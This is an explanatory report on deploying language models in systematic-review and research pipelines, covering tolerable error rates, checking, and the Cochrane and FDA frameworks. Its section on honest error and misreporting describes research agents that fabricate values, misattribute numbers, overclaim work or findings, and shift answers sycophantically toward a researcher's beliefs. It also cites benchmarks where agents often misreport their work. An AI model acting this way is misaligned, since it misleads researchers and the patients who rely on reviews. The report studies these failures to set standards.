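# Deploying language models in scientific research pipelines: acceptable error rates and alignment before use

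## What a research pipeline is and how a language model can fail in it

A research pipeline is a sequence of research steps, each using the output of the one before. A team that reviews medical trials, for instance, searches the databases, discards irrelevant papers, copies numbers from the rest, combines them and writes up the answer. Large language models can now attempt all of these steps, and researchers use them both for single steps and for whole projects. Whether a model should do such work depends on the task as much as on the model, because an error that hardly matters in a rough survey of a field may be unacceptable in a review that doctors will rely on.

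*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) defines language models as statistical models of human language that can predict the next token of a text, such as a word or a character. Large language models are neural networks with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. They produce an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. If a researcher asks for a number that a paper does not contain, a model may reply that the number is missing or give a plausible one, and it produces either reply by this same process.

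Scientists disagree about how to regard language models used in research, and Binz and colleagues present several opposing views. Schulz and colleagues liken a model to a knowledgeable research assistant, who also makes mistakes and whose work scientists check under existing rules. Bender, Bergstrom and West argue that a model captures the forms of words but not the information people get from reading them. They prefer small, specialised tools, each evaluated on the exact task it is for. Task-by-task evaluation makes sense even if a model is like an assistant, because being good at proofreading doesn't qualify an assistant to run the statistics.

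A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research steps itself, using tools such as code and search. The software around the model, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results so that the model can choose its next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it selects the next action within at least one stage of the research, but not if a person drives every step with single prompts.

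### The steps of a pipeline

A systematic review, which gathers and combines all the studies on a clearly stated question by explicit methods, shows the steps well.

The literature search comes first. Someone writes a query, and the databases return a list of records. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) defines a record in its glossary as the title or abstract of a report as listed in a database. The report is the document, and the study is the investigation it describes, such as a clinical trial. One study may have several reports. A model can write the query or run the search, and a badly chosen query excludes studies before anyone has seen them.

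Screening separates the records that meet the review's criteria from those that do not, usually by abstract first and then by full text. Cochrane, an international organisation that prepares reviews of health evidence, advises two review authors to screen independently to reduce error and bias (Cochrane, 2022). A model can replace one or both of them.

In data extraction, the reviewers copy the values they need from each included study, such as how many people took part, what the researchers measured and how large the effect was. In the analysis, they combine these values, usually through meta-analysis, a weighted average of the studies' results in which more precise studies generally count for more. A model can write and run the code for this, but it may have to make choices that the code does not settle, such as which of two time points to use. In the write-up, the reviewers describe the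 data and analysis in prose and tables and state their claims.

Projects that run new experiments start with an idea and a design, and an experiment replaces extraction. Each step still depends on the one before it.

A model's work is easier to check when it does one step than when it runs the whole pipeline. A researcher who uses a model only to screen abstracts can compare its output with the input. An agent that runs the whole project passes its own outputs from step to step, perhaps without anyone reading them, and then writes the only account of the work that most readers will see. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of agent, which receives a scientific paper and must write a finished follow-up paper. Current agents often misreport their work in this setting.

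### Honest error and four kinds of misreporting

Suppose researchers are reviewing trials to find out whether walking programmes lower blood pressure. In one trial, systolic pressure in the walking group fell by 6.2 points after 12 weeks and 3.8 points after 24 weeks. The difference from the control group was clear at 12 weeks, but at 24 weeks it was too small to rule out chance. The trial's paper does not give the number of people who dropped out.

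An honest error is a mistake in work that took place and that the report describes truthfully, as when a model reads a table and enters 2.6 where the paper has 6.2. US rules exclude honest error from research misconduct but do not define it. According to Foley's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary of those rules, a draft described it as "a mistake made in good faith", but officials dropped the phrase after commenters called it unnecessary. Good faith is hard to establish in a language model, so the terms here describe outputs rather than motives.

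Fabrication is reporting a result, source or action that never existed. For example, the model enters 7 for the number of dropouts, a figure with no basis in the paper. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines fabrication in nearly the same way in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct also requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and HHS counts indifference to a known risk of fabrication as reckless. This could plausibly cover a researcher who passes on a model's invented numbers without caring whether they are real.

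Misattribution is reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, the model enters 3.8 as the fall after 12 weeks when that number belongs to a different result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) distinguish misattribution from fabrication by checking the files behind a paper. They label a number "traceable" if the files give it for the quantity the paper describes, "wrong source" if the files give it only for something else, and "not found" if nothing in the files supports it. They do not treat "not found" as proof of fabrication, because an agent may have computed the value without saving it.

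Overclaiming is reporting more work, or stronger findings, than the record supports. For example, a write-up might claim a lasting benefit at 24 weeks that the trial did not show, or say that the model read the full paper when it had read only the abstract and one table. The line between overclaiming and fabrication is not sharp. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaiming" only for cases where the experiment ran but the conclusion goes beyond the results. It treats describing a procedure that the code never implements as a separate and more serious failure. In this report, describing a procedure that never took place counts as fabrication.

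Sycophancy is shifting an answer toward what the user seems to want, against the evidence. Suppose the review's protocol names 24 weeks as the main time point, but the researcher mentions being sure that walking works. The model then uses the more favorable 12-week figure and calls it more relevant, though it would have followed the protocol if the researcher had not shared that belief. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes how a researcher's stated expectation, or a request for supportive evidence, can shape the output in place of the data.

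Definitions of sycophancy vary more than those of the other failures. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes calling a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response moves toward it, and the move weakens independent judgement or needed correction. Agreement alone does not qualify, and a sycophantic answer can be factually correct. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit forms, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, from implicit ones, such as selective evidence, framing and omission. The walking example is implicit, and a fact-check would pass it because every number in it is correct.

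A crash stops the pipeline, and a blank cell leaves a gap that the next step cannot fill. Fabricated, misattributed, overclaimed and sycophantic outputs have the same form as good ones, so the next step accepts them. An honest error can slip through too, but rechecking the same table will usually expose it. The other failures need different checks. A reader who looks for the misattributed figure 3.8 in the trial paper will find it and may be reassured. Catching the misattribution requires provenance, the recorded path from a reported result back to the data and the run that produced it. Fei and colleagues point out that many failures leave no trace in the report, so someone has to compare the write-up with the logs and code to catch an overclaim. Sycophancy may show up only when someone reruns the analysis without the cue.

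### Measuring errors and checks

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a method finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. Suppose a model screens 100 records, of which 10 belong in the review. It keeps 9 of these 10, so its sensitivity is 90%. It rejects 72 of the 90 that do not belong, so its specificity is 80%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can mislead here because a model that rejected every record would be 90% accurate without finding any of the 10 that belong.

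Catch rate, or sensitivity, is the probability that a check flags an error that is present. If a table contains 20 wrong values and a check flags 15 of them, its catch rate is 75%. Escape probability is the probability that an error passes every check and reaches the final result. If this is the only check, the escape probability is 25%, since 5 of the 20 errors pass.

Adding another check that catches 60% of errors when used alone would reduce the escape probability to 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%, or 2 errors in 20, if the two checks miss errors independently. But the 8 errors in 20 that the added check misses may include all 5 that the original check misses. In that case the added check catches no additional errors, and the escape probability stays at 25%.

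Flagging an error does not repair it, so *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) measures three more quantities. The fix rate is the probability that a flagged error gets repaired. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a check flags a correct step, and the breakage rate is the probability that the needless correction then damages that step. If false alarms and breakage are both common, a check can make the pipeline worse.

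### Targeted alignment

Alignment, broadly, is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Much of it happens in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text. General safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and respect social norms. Targeted alignment trains or adjusts a model against specific failures that matter in its intended use, which here are fabrication, overclaiming and sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one method. The model first answers a plain task under a short instruction to be honest. Training then teaches it to give the same answer when the task comes with pressure to say something else.

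General safety training does not ensure that a model is faithful to its input, and may even make it less so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment, in the sense of safety refusals and social norms, from faithfulness, which means that a model follows its input or says openly when it does not. For example, an old trial report may credit a supplement with a cure that later work disproved. A reviewer extracting data needs the claim as the report states it, but a model trained to avoid spreading misinformation may soften or reverse the claim without saying so. That would make the model unfit for extraction, even though it is safe in the ordinary sense.

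Checks placed around a model examine its output without changing the model. The checker may be a person, a second model or a program that traces each number to a log file. Some checkers are close to perfect, though literature reviews have no such checker. Ding and colleagues give the example of formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant verifies every step of a proof and so determines what counts as proved, regardless of what the model predicts.

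Training a model reduces the number of errors it makes, and checking its output reduces the share that go uncaught. Suppose a model gets 40 values in 1,000 wrong. Training that halves the error rate leaves 20 wrong values. Without that training, a check that catches 75% of errors leaves 10. Using both leaves 5, provided that someone corrects every flagged value and that the errors that remain after training are as easy to catch as the ones it removed. The remaining errors may well be harder to catch.

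### A review of 5,000 records

The calculations in later sections use one invented review. Its search returns 5,000 records, 40 of which are for eligible studies. For simplicity, each eligible study has one record, and each record gets one screening decision.

| Step | What the model handles | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Records found | 5,000 |
| Screening | Records to keep / to reject | 40 / 4,960 |
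| Data extraction | Values, 20 from each eligible study | 800 |
| Analysis | Pooled result from the extracted values | 1 |
| Write-up | Factual claims in the report | 200 |

Eligible studies make up 0.8% of the records, a low but realistic share. One published review, whose abstract Page and colleagues reprint, identified 8,122 records and found 21 eligible.

The acceptable error rate in this review may differ from step to step, since a wrongly kept record takes someone only a few minutes to read, while wrongly rejecting a study loses all 20 of its values. Errors can also build up, because a wrong value enters the pooled result, and many of the 200 claims may depend on that result.

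Deciding what evidence would justify giving a model a task requires a context of use and a reliability threshold. The context of use is the exact task, along with the data, the oversight and the decision that depends on it. Screening English-language abstracts while a person rereads every rejection is a different context from screening them unsupervised for a treatment guideline. The reliability threshold is the highest error rate at which a model may do the task, stated with a level of confidence, such as at most 2% of extracted values wrong, with 95% confidence. The threshold needs a confidence level because a test covers only a sample. A model that gets 5% of values wrong at random has about a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 20 values.

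## Working out how much error a research task can bear

An error limit, such as 2% wrong values, needs a reason, and no single limit suits every task. The right limit depends on how much harm an uncaught error does, how likely an error is to go uncaught, and how often the people who currently do the work make errors.

### The break-even rate

One way to set a limit is to compare the total cost of a model's work with that of a person's. For each item, such as one extracted value, let p be the error rate, e the escape probability, C the cost of doing the work and L the loss from one escaped error. An error must both occur and escape to do harm, so the expected loss is p × e × L. With m for the model and h for the human, the model is acceptable when

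p_m e_m L + C_m ≤ p_h e_h L + C_h

Subtracting C_m from both sides and dividing by e_m L gives the highest tolerable error rate for the model:

p_m = (p_h e_h L + C_h − C_m) / (e_m L)

Suppose people get 2% of values wrong, half of all errors go undetected, whether a person or the model makes them, and extracting a value costs $2 by hand and $0.20 by model. If an undetected error costs $100, human work costs $2 + 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $3 per value. Subtracting the model's $0.20 leaves $2.80 to cover its errors. Each error costs $50 on average, since half go undetected, so the model breaks even at an error rate of 2.80 / 50 = 5.6%. If an undetected error costs $10,000, the break-even rate falls to 101.80 / 5,000, or about 2.04%.

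The $2 figure is realistic. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite an estimate of 53 minutes to extract the data from one study. If the study has 20 values, that is just over two and a half minutes per value, or about $2 at $45 an hour. The cost gap between human and model may be wider than tenfold. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, extraction by a model cost about $4.50, compared with about $520 for the same work by people at the minimum wage.

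Writing the formula as a sum shows why the limit falls as the stakes rise:

p_m = p_h e_h / e_m + (C_h − C_m) / (e_m L)

The first term is the human error rate, adjusted for any difference in how easily errors escape. The second is the extra tolerance from saving money, which shrinks towards zero as L grows, so for large losses the limit is p_h e_h / e_m. If the model's errors are four times as likely to escape as a person's, the tolerable rate falls to a quarter of the human one.

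| Loss from an escaped error | Tolerable rate if half of all errors escape | Tolerable rate if 20% of human and 80% of model errors escape |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 38% | 23% |
| $100 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| $1,000 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| $10,000 | 2.04% | 0.5% |

There is some reason to expect model errors to escape checking more easily. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that wrong information entered by the model usually came from elsewhere in the same paper. For example, the model gave the number of participants at the start as the number at follow-up. A checker who searches the paper for such a number will find it and may miss the error. But the model's most common error was to mark a field "not specified" when the paper did contain the information, and a checker can see at once which fields need a second look. The fourfold ratio is only an illustration.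 In mathematics, a proof assistant brings e close to zero, so even a very high error rate is tolerable.

Breaking even means total costs are equal, but the quality of the work may still fall. At $100 per escaped error, the formula allows the model 45 wrong values out of 800, of which about 22 reach the finished review, while a person would make 16 errors and let 8 through. This may be a fair trade if the people who save the money also suffer the errors. It is harder to defend when a research team saves the money and patients bear the loss. In that case, the team could drop the second term and use p_h e_h / e_m regardless of L.

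L is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because many escaped errors change nothing and a few reverse a conclusion. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, corrected the data in 288 flawed meta-analyses and reran them. The results of 19 (6.6%) gained or lost statistical significance. If each such change cost $100,000, a flawed meta-analysis would cost $6,600 on average. A team can use even a rough estimate like this to judge whether its task belongs near the top or bottom of the table.

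### How often people get it wrong

The 2% human error rate above is invented, and measured rates are mostly higher. For screening, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). Its 280 participants used the online platform Cochrane Crowd to make 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. At those rates, one screener would lose about 5 of the 40 eligible studies in the invented review, and a pair would lose about 1. Pairs also kept more irrelevant abstracts. Their specificity was 69%, compared with 79% for single screeners, which would mean about 500 more papers to read in full in the invented review.

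Professional reviewers may do better, but individuals differ greatly. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, gathered four evaluations covering 23 screenings by nine reviewers. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. Experienced reviewers missed a median of 3%, and less experienced reviewers missed a median of 13%.

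In 25 reviews from one US centre, Wang and colleagues counted every abstract decision by a single reviewer that disagreed with the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.8%, but most of these errors must have been records wrongly kept, since the reviewers passed 18% of records at the abstract stage and only 5.5% reached the final reviews. The method also can't detect a study that both reviewers wrongly rejected. As a benchmark for a model, the error rate has the same weakness as overall accuracy, because a model that rejected every record would have an error rate of 5.5%, about half the human rate.

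Data extraction often goes wrong too. Xu and colleagues checked 10,386 trial entries in published meta-analyses of adverse events (unwanted medical events during treatment) against the trials' papers and registry records, and could not reproduce 17.0% of them. In about two-fifths of these cases, the outcome was ambiguous or missing in the sources, so nobody could tell what the right number was. The rest, about 10% of all entries, were definite errors.

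These errors reached publication, although 83% of the reviews reported using two extractors. The 10% is therefore already an estimate of p_h × e_h for a whole trial entry. A team that multiplied it by an escape probability again would set its limit too low.

How much a second person helps is less certain than review manuals suggest. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 100 participants to extract data from either drug trials or trials of other treatments, then had them switch. According to the study's preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), the participants were postgraduate students, and they made errors in extracting data from 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After double-checking, the data from 45% and 40% still had errors. Errors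 remained in about two-thirds of the trials where students had made them, which suggests an e_h nearer 0.67 than 0.5, at least for students.

Experience seems to matter less in data extraction than in screening. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a study by Horton and colleagues in which reviewers with little, moderate and substantial experience all had median error rates of 24% to 26%.

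*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison for someone choosing between a person and a model. In six ongoing reviews, it compared data extraction by people alone with extraction by a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that a person then verified. Across 9,341 data items from 63 studies, the human-only process got 11.0% wrong and the assisted process 9.0%. Major error rates were 2.7% and 2.5%, too close to tell apart. The assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, so by the formula it was the better choice in those reviews. The newest model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date, and current models may do better. But a person checked every extraction, so the result doesn't support removing the checker.

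Errors also enter when researchers write up their statistics. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to recalculate 258,105 p-values from eight journals, using the other numbers printed beside each one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Of the reported p-values, 9.7% did not match the recalculated ones, and 1.4% were wrong enough to change whether the result counted as significant. Half of the articles with such tests had at least one mismatch, and about one in eight had at least one that changed whether a result counted as significant. *Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Experimental Linguistics* found almost the same shares of articles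 with these errors.

Statcheck also makes errors. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, it extracted only two-thirds of the results and reported a mismatch rate of 7.2%, compared with 4.3% by hand. The rates for serious mismatches were much closer, at 1.0% with Statcheck and 0.9% by hand, so the 1.4% is probably the safer baseline.

### The case for and against "no worse than a human"

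Wang and colleagues conclude that an automated screening tool with error rates similar to those of humans is "likely adequate", and suggest pairing it with a human reviewer. This rule is attractive because demanding perfection would mean rejecting tools that are better than current practice. The formula supports the rule when model and human errors go undetected equally often and the loss is large, because the tolerable rate is then almost exactly the human rate. But the rule compares only p_m with p_h, so it is too strict for cheap, low-stakes work and too lenient when a model's errors are harder to catch.

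Requiring a model to match human performance also leaves open which humans it should match. A model that misses 13% of eligible studies does as well as the single screeners in the randomised trial, but misses over four times as many as the pairs did. Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* that medical reviews call for a sensitivity of at least 95%, which pairs reached in that trial and single screeners did not. The trial's conclusion was that single screening is not good enough for systematic reviews but may be for rapid reviews, which accept lower standards to get an answer sooner. The fair baseline is the process the model would replace. If the model would replace one member of a pair, the human-model pair should be compared with the two-human pair.

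One objection is that a careless person harms only a few reviews, while one model may repeat the same mistake in thousands. Repetition matters because scattered errors partly cancel out. If four of 40 equally weighted trials of walking programmes have blood pressure results that are wrong by 5 points in random directions, the pooled result typically moves by about 0.25 points. If all four are wrong in the same direction, it moves by 0.5. A model that makes this mistake in all 40 trials moves the pooled result by 5 points, and it will do the same in the next review that uses similar papers. The formula does not account for this because it assumes every escaped error does the same damage, however many others accompany it.

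Defenders of the rule can reply that people repeat mistakes too. Waffenschmidt and colleagues describe a reviewer who screened for three reviews and missed 58%, 19% and 17% of the eligible studies, enough to change the findings substantially each time. Different reviewers also make the same mistake. In 221 of the entries that Xu and colleagues examined, reviewers had recorded zero events where the trial had not reported the outcome, which tends to make a harmful treatment look harmless. A model's repeated mistake is also cheaper to fix once someone finds it, since rerunning the model costs a few dollars, far less than re-employing a team of extractors.

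These replies show that human error isn't random, but they don't address scale, since one reviewer's blind spot affects only that reviewer's work. A team can partly meet the objection by measuring the error rate separately for each kind of paper or table, because the average can be low even if the model always misreads one format.

Another objection is that cheaper reviews will probably mean more of them, and at a constant error rate more reviews contain more errors. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of published systematic reviews had already risen from 1,024 in 1991 to 28,959 in 2014. Models now remove much of the remaining cost. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening a whole review with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cost between $0.14 and $1.93.

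A larger total number of errors is not by itself an argument against producing more reviews, since the additional reviews also bring benefits, but this holds only if checking keeps pace with output. Suppose a team produces 800 values, has time to check all of them, and catches half of the errors. If it then produces 8,000 values with the same time for checking, it can check only a tenth of them, and the probability that an error escapes rises from 50% to 95%. With a human error rate of 2% and half of human errors escaping, the high-stakes limit for the model's error rate falls from 2% to about 1.05%. A model with the same 2% error rate as a human would therefore meet the limit before the expansion but exceed it afterward.

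Responsibility for an error is harder to assign when a model makes it. When a person extracts a wrong number, colleagues know whom to ask, and that person can learn from the mistake. With a model, the blame could fall on the developer, the researcher who wrote the prompt or the colleague who approved the output. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) reports that Cochrane and three other research bodies say researchers remain responsible for the final output. This accountability lowers the risk only if the responsible person has the time and records to check the work. Someone who approves 8,000 values after checking 800 can do little to prevent errors in the rest.

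"No worse than a human" is a reasonable minimum standard if the comparison counts the errors that remain at the end of the whole process and someone has looked for repeated mistakes. It is a low standard for tasks that humans do poorly.

### Generating ideas and extracting safety data

Tolerance for error depends most on whether a person will judge each output or the output goes straight into a result. Reiter, in *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?*, draws this distinction for text in general. Errors are probably acceptable in a draft or a suggestion to a writer. In a summary of a medical consultation, a mistake about whether the patient is vomiting is critical, but one about whether the patient's wife is vomiting may be tolerable. Reiter adds that some errors are easier to notice than others. A weather forecast with a wind direction of "NWAL" is plainly wrong, but few students would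 notice if a chatbot's answer listed 32 general-purpose registers for a processor that has 31.

Generating research ideas is like drafting. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 50 possible reasons why the benefit of walking programmes fades. If 45 are useless, the researcher loses perhaps an hour and may still gain five ideas worth testing. With the costs used earlier and a loss of only $4 per escaped error, the formula gives a maximum acceptable error rate of 92%. This leaves out the cost of correcting errors that someone catches, which matters when L is this small. If each caught error costs $2 to correct, the limit drops to 62%, which is still very high. The loss stays low only while a person decides which ideas to pursue. If a research agent picks a bad idea and runs months of experiments on it, the error becomes expensive.

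Safety data can bear little error because serious harms are rare, so a single wrong count can change the result. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each group, where two die in the treatment group and one in the control group. The relative risk, which is the death rate with treatment divided by the rate without it, is 2. If an extractor enters one death instead of two for the treatment group, the relative risk falls to 1 and the apparent doubling of deaths disappears. Studies of other outcomes have found less damage. Jones and colleagues, as summarised by Mathes and colleagues, found errors in half of the reviews they checked, but none affected a review's conclusions.

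For safety data, L is large, so the savings term almost vanishes, leaving p_h e_h / e_m. But if the reviews that Xu and colleagues examined are typical, matching the human process would mean accepting definite errors in about one trial entry in ten. Using a person and a model together may be better than using either alone. Suppose a person extracts each value, a model extracts it again for $0.20, and resolving their disagreements cuts the escape probability from 50% to 20%. With a 2% human error rate and a loss of $10,000, the cost per value falls from $102 to about $42, excluding the time spent on disagreements. With a loss of $10, the second extraction costs more than it saves.

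## Error limits set by review bodies and regulators

The break-even formula needs a figure for the loss from an escaped error, which few research teams have. Cochrane instead set numerical limits for AI tools in a study of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, has proposed a procedure for working out how much evidence a model needs before anyone relies on it.

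### The CESAR study

The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods (CESAR) tests AI tools in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had already used an automation tool, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

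CESAR covers title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. In the control arm, two trained researchers complete each step independently (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*). The study compares this with the same task done by a tool alone and by a tool with human help. The team allocates tools by block randomisation, which keeps the groups about equal in size, and repeats each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results stay the same (Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*). The reviews are a small convenience sample and the planned statistics are only descriptive, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of review.

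The design comes from adaptive platform trials, which doctors used during the COVID-19 pandemic to test several treatments against one shared control group. Investigators can drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again. This suits AI tools because a conventional evaluation may be out of date before anyone can use it, as Gartlehner points out in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* Cochrane chose two tools from 48 submissions, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and kept five more in reserve. Fixing the error limits in advance leaves less room for favouritism, which matters here because RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner declares no personal interest in either tool.

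*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) gives two limits, and the team stops using a tool if it crosses either one.

| Measure | Futility boundary | Non-inferiority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity, full-text screening only | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
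| Major errors in extraction | above 3% | above 2% |

A major error is one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. There is no limit on less serious errors. A tool must also reach a minimum score on a usability questionnaire.

The futility boundary is the minimum acceptable performance, and it applies to the point estimate, the single best estimate of performance from the data. The non-inferiority margin is the performance researchers hope for, and it applies to the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible true values around the point estimate. A tool fails if even the most favorable value in that range falls short of the margin.

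Suppose a tool finds 33 of 40 eligible studies. Its sensitivity is 82.5%, which is above the 80% boundary, but the tool is removed from the study because its interval, about 68% to 91%, excludes 95%. A tool that finds 36 of 40 has a sensitivity of 90% and stays, because its interval of about 77% to 96% includes 95%. Staying in the study therefore means only that the data have not ruled out a sensitivity of 95%. A team deciding whether to rely on a tool should check that the lower end of the interval is above the team's limit, which requires a much larger test.

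The rule for major errors is ambiguous. Flemyng's table applies the upper confidence limit to every measure, and the explanation below it describes this limit as the "most optimistic estimate", but for an error rate the most optimistic estimate is the lower limit. Gartlehner's slides contain the same mismatch. A tool that makes 12 major errors in 800 values has a major error rate of 1.5%, with a confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.6%. It would fail on the upper limit but pass on the lower one. The team probably intends the lower limit, because the stated purpose is to drop tools that show too little promise.

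Most of the limits are based on opinion, and none is an estimate of the harm that errors cause. Gartlehner set the futility boundary at the 25th percentile of the expectations users reported in a survey, and the non-inferiority margin at the 75th. For major errors, the slides cite the comparison of human and assisted extraction in six reviews, described earlier. The slides give 90% and 98% for extraction sensitivity and 3% and 2.5% for major errors, which differ slightly from the figures in Flemyng's table.

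In the invented review, a tool with 95% sensitivity would miss 2 of the 40 eligible studies on average. Its chance of finding all 40 would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. To have a 50% chance, it would need a sensitivity of 98.3%. Pairs of human screeners missed 3% in the randomised trial, so a tool with 95% sensitivity could still miss more studies than the two-person process it would replace.

CESAR has no specificity limit for abstracts, presumably because keeping an ineligible abstract does little harm. If the 60% specificity limit applied to the invented review's single screening decision, a tool that just met it would let through 1,984 of the 4,960 ineligible records.

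At 97% extraction sensitivity, the tool would miss 24 of the 800 values. At a 2% major error rate, 16 values would be badly wrong. If these errors fall at random, a study with 20 values has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of containing at least one major error, so about 13 of the 40 studies would be affected. If the tool instead fails on one kind of table, fewer studies would be affected, but each of them would contain more errors.

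The CESAR team also plans to trace how errors affect meta-analyses and ratings of the evidence's certainty, which the break-even formula leaves out. Cochrane listed the study among its current work in September 2026 without giving results, and no interim results appear to be public.

### RAISE and the joint position of the review bodies

Cochrane's advice for other reviews contains no numerical limits. It draws on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a collection of three papers, the third of which is about selecting and using tools. As Flemyng describes it, a team begins with five questions:

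1. What is the purpose of the tool?
2. Where did the training, testing and validation data come from?
3. Has someone validated the tool, and does it perform well enough?
4. Is it usable, and do its users have the necessary skills?
5. Are its workings, licence terms and documentation open and available?

The team can reject the tool at any point, for example because it has no published validation in a relevant setting, others cannot replicate its results, or the claims about its performance come only from the developer.

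RAISE also grades each use of AI at each stage of a review. The most favourable grade is "acceptable for use", which requires only a disclosure and a brief justification. The next three grades are use with human verification, use after validation within the review, and exploratory or supplementary use. The lowest is "not acceptable". RAISE currently gives all tools built on language models or other generative AI the same overall verdict, "proceed with mitigations". Under this verdict, a team must either have people verify the output or test the tool inside its own review.

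Flemyng justifies this verdict by arguing that the inner workings of these models are poorly understood. One objection is that we can count the studies a model misses without understanding how it works, just as we can for a human reviewer. The verdict also treats strong and weak models alike. But opacity does make it harder to predict from one review how a model will perform in the next, and measured performance varies enough between reviews to justify a local test.

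A local test can be hard to do well because the sample may contain few eligible studies. If the team in the invented review screened 500 of its 5,000 records by hand to check a model, it would find about four eligible studies. A model with a sensitivity of only 80%, CESAR's futility boundary, would have a 41% chance of finding all four, giving it a measured sensitivity of 100%.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the shared position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy reviews), JBI (health evidence) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE). Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must keep human oversight and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study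 is eligible, but generally need not report help with spelling or grammar.

The statement asks authors to consider who will use the review, how much risk of error is acceptable in its findings and what could reduce that risk. It also recognises that AI may improve on current practice. Rapid reviews often rely on one person to screen abstracts, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest adding AI as a second reviewer to catch some of the studies that person misses.

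Authors have to show that a tool is good enough, but Flemyng acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the level of performance or confidence required. Flemyng advises teams that set their own thresholds to do so in advance. Otherwise a team can see a tool's results and then decide that they were acceptable.

### The FDA's risk-based procedure

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and most literature reviews also fall outside its scope, but a research team could borrow its method.

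The procedure has seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use, and assesses the risk of using the model in that context. It then writes a plan to establish that the output is credible, carries it out, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA defines model risk as a combination of model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision would do. It is therefore different from the chance that the model is wrong. The FDA treats model risk as a judgement and gives no formula, though people sometimes summarise it as influence times consequence.

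In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone determines which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so its use requires strong evidence. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

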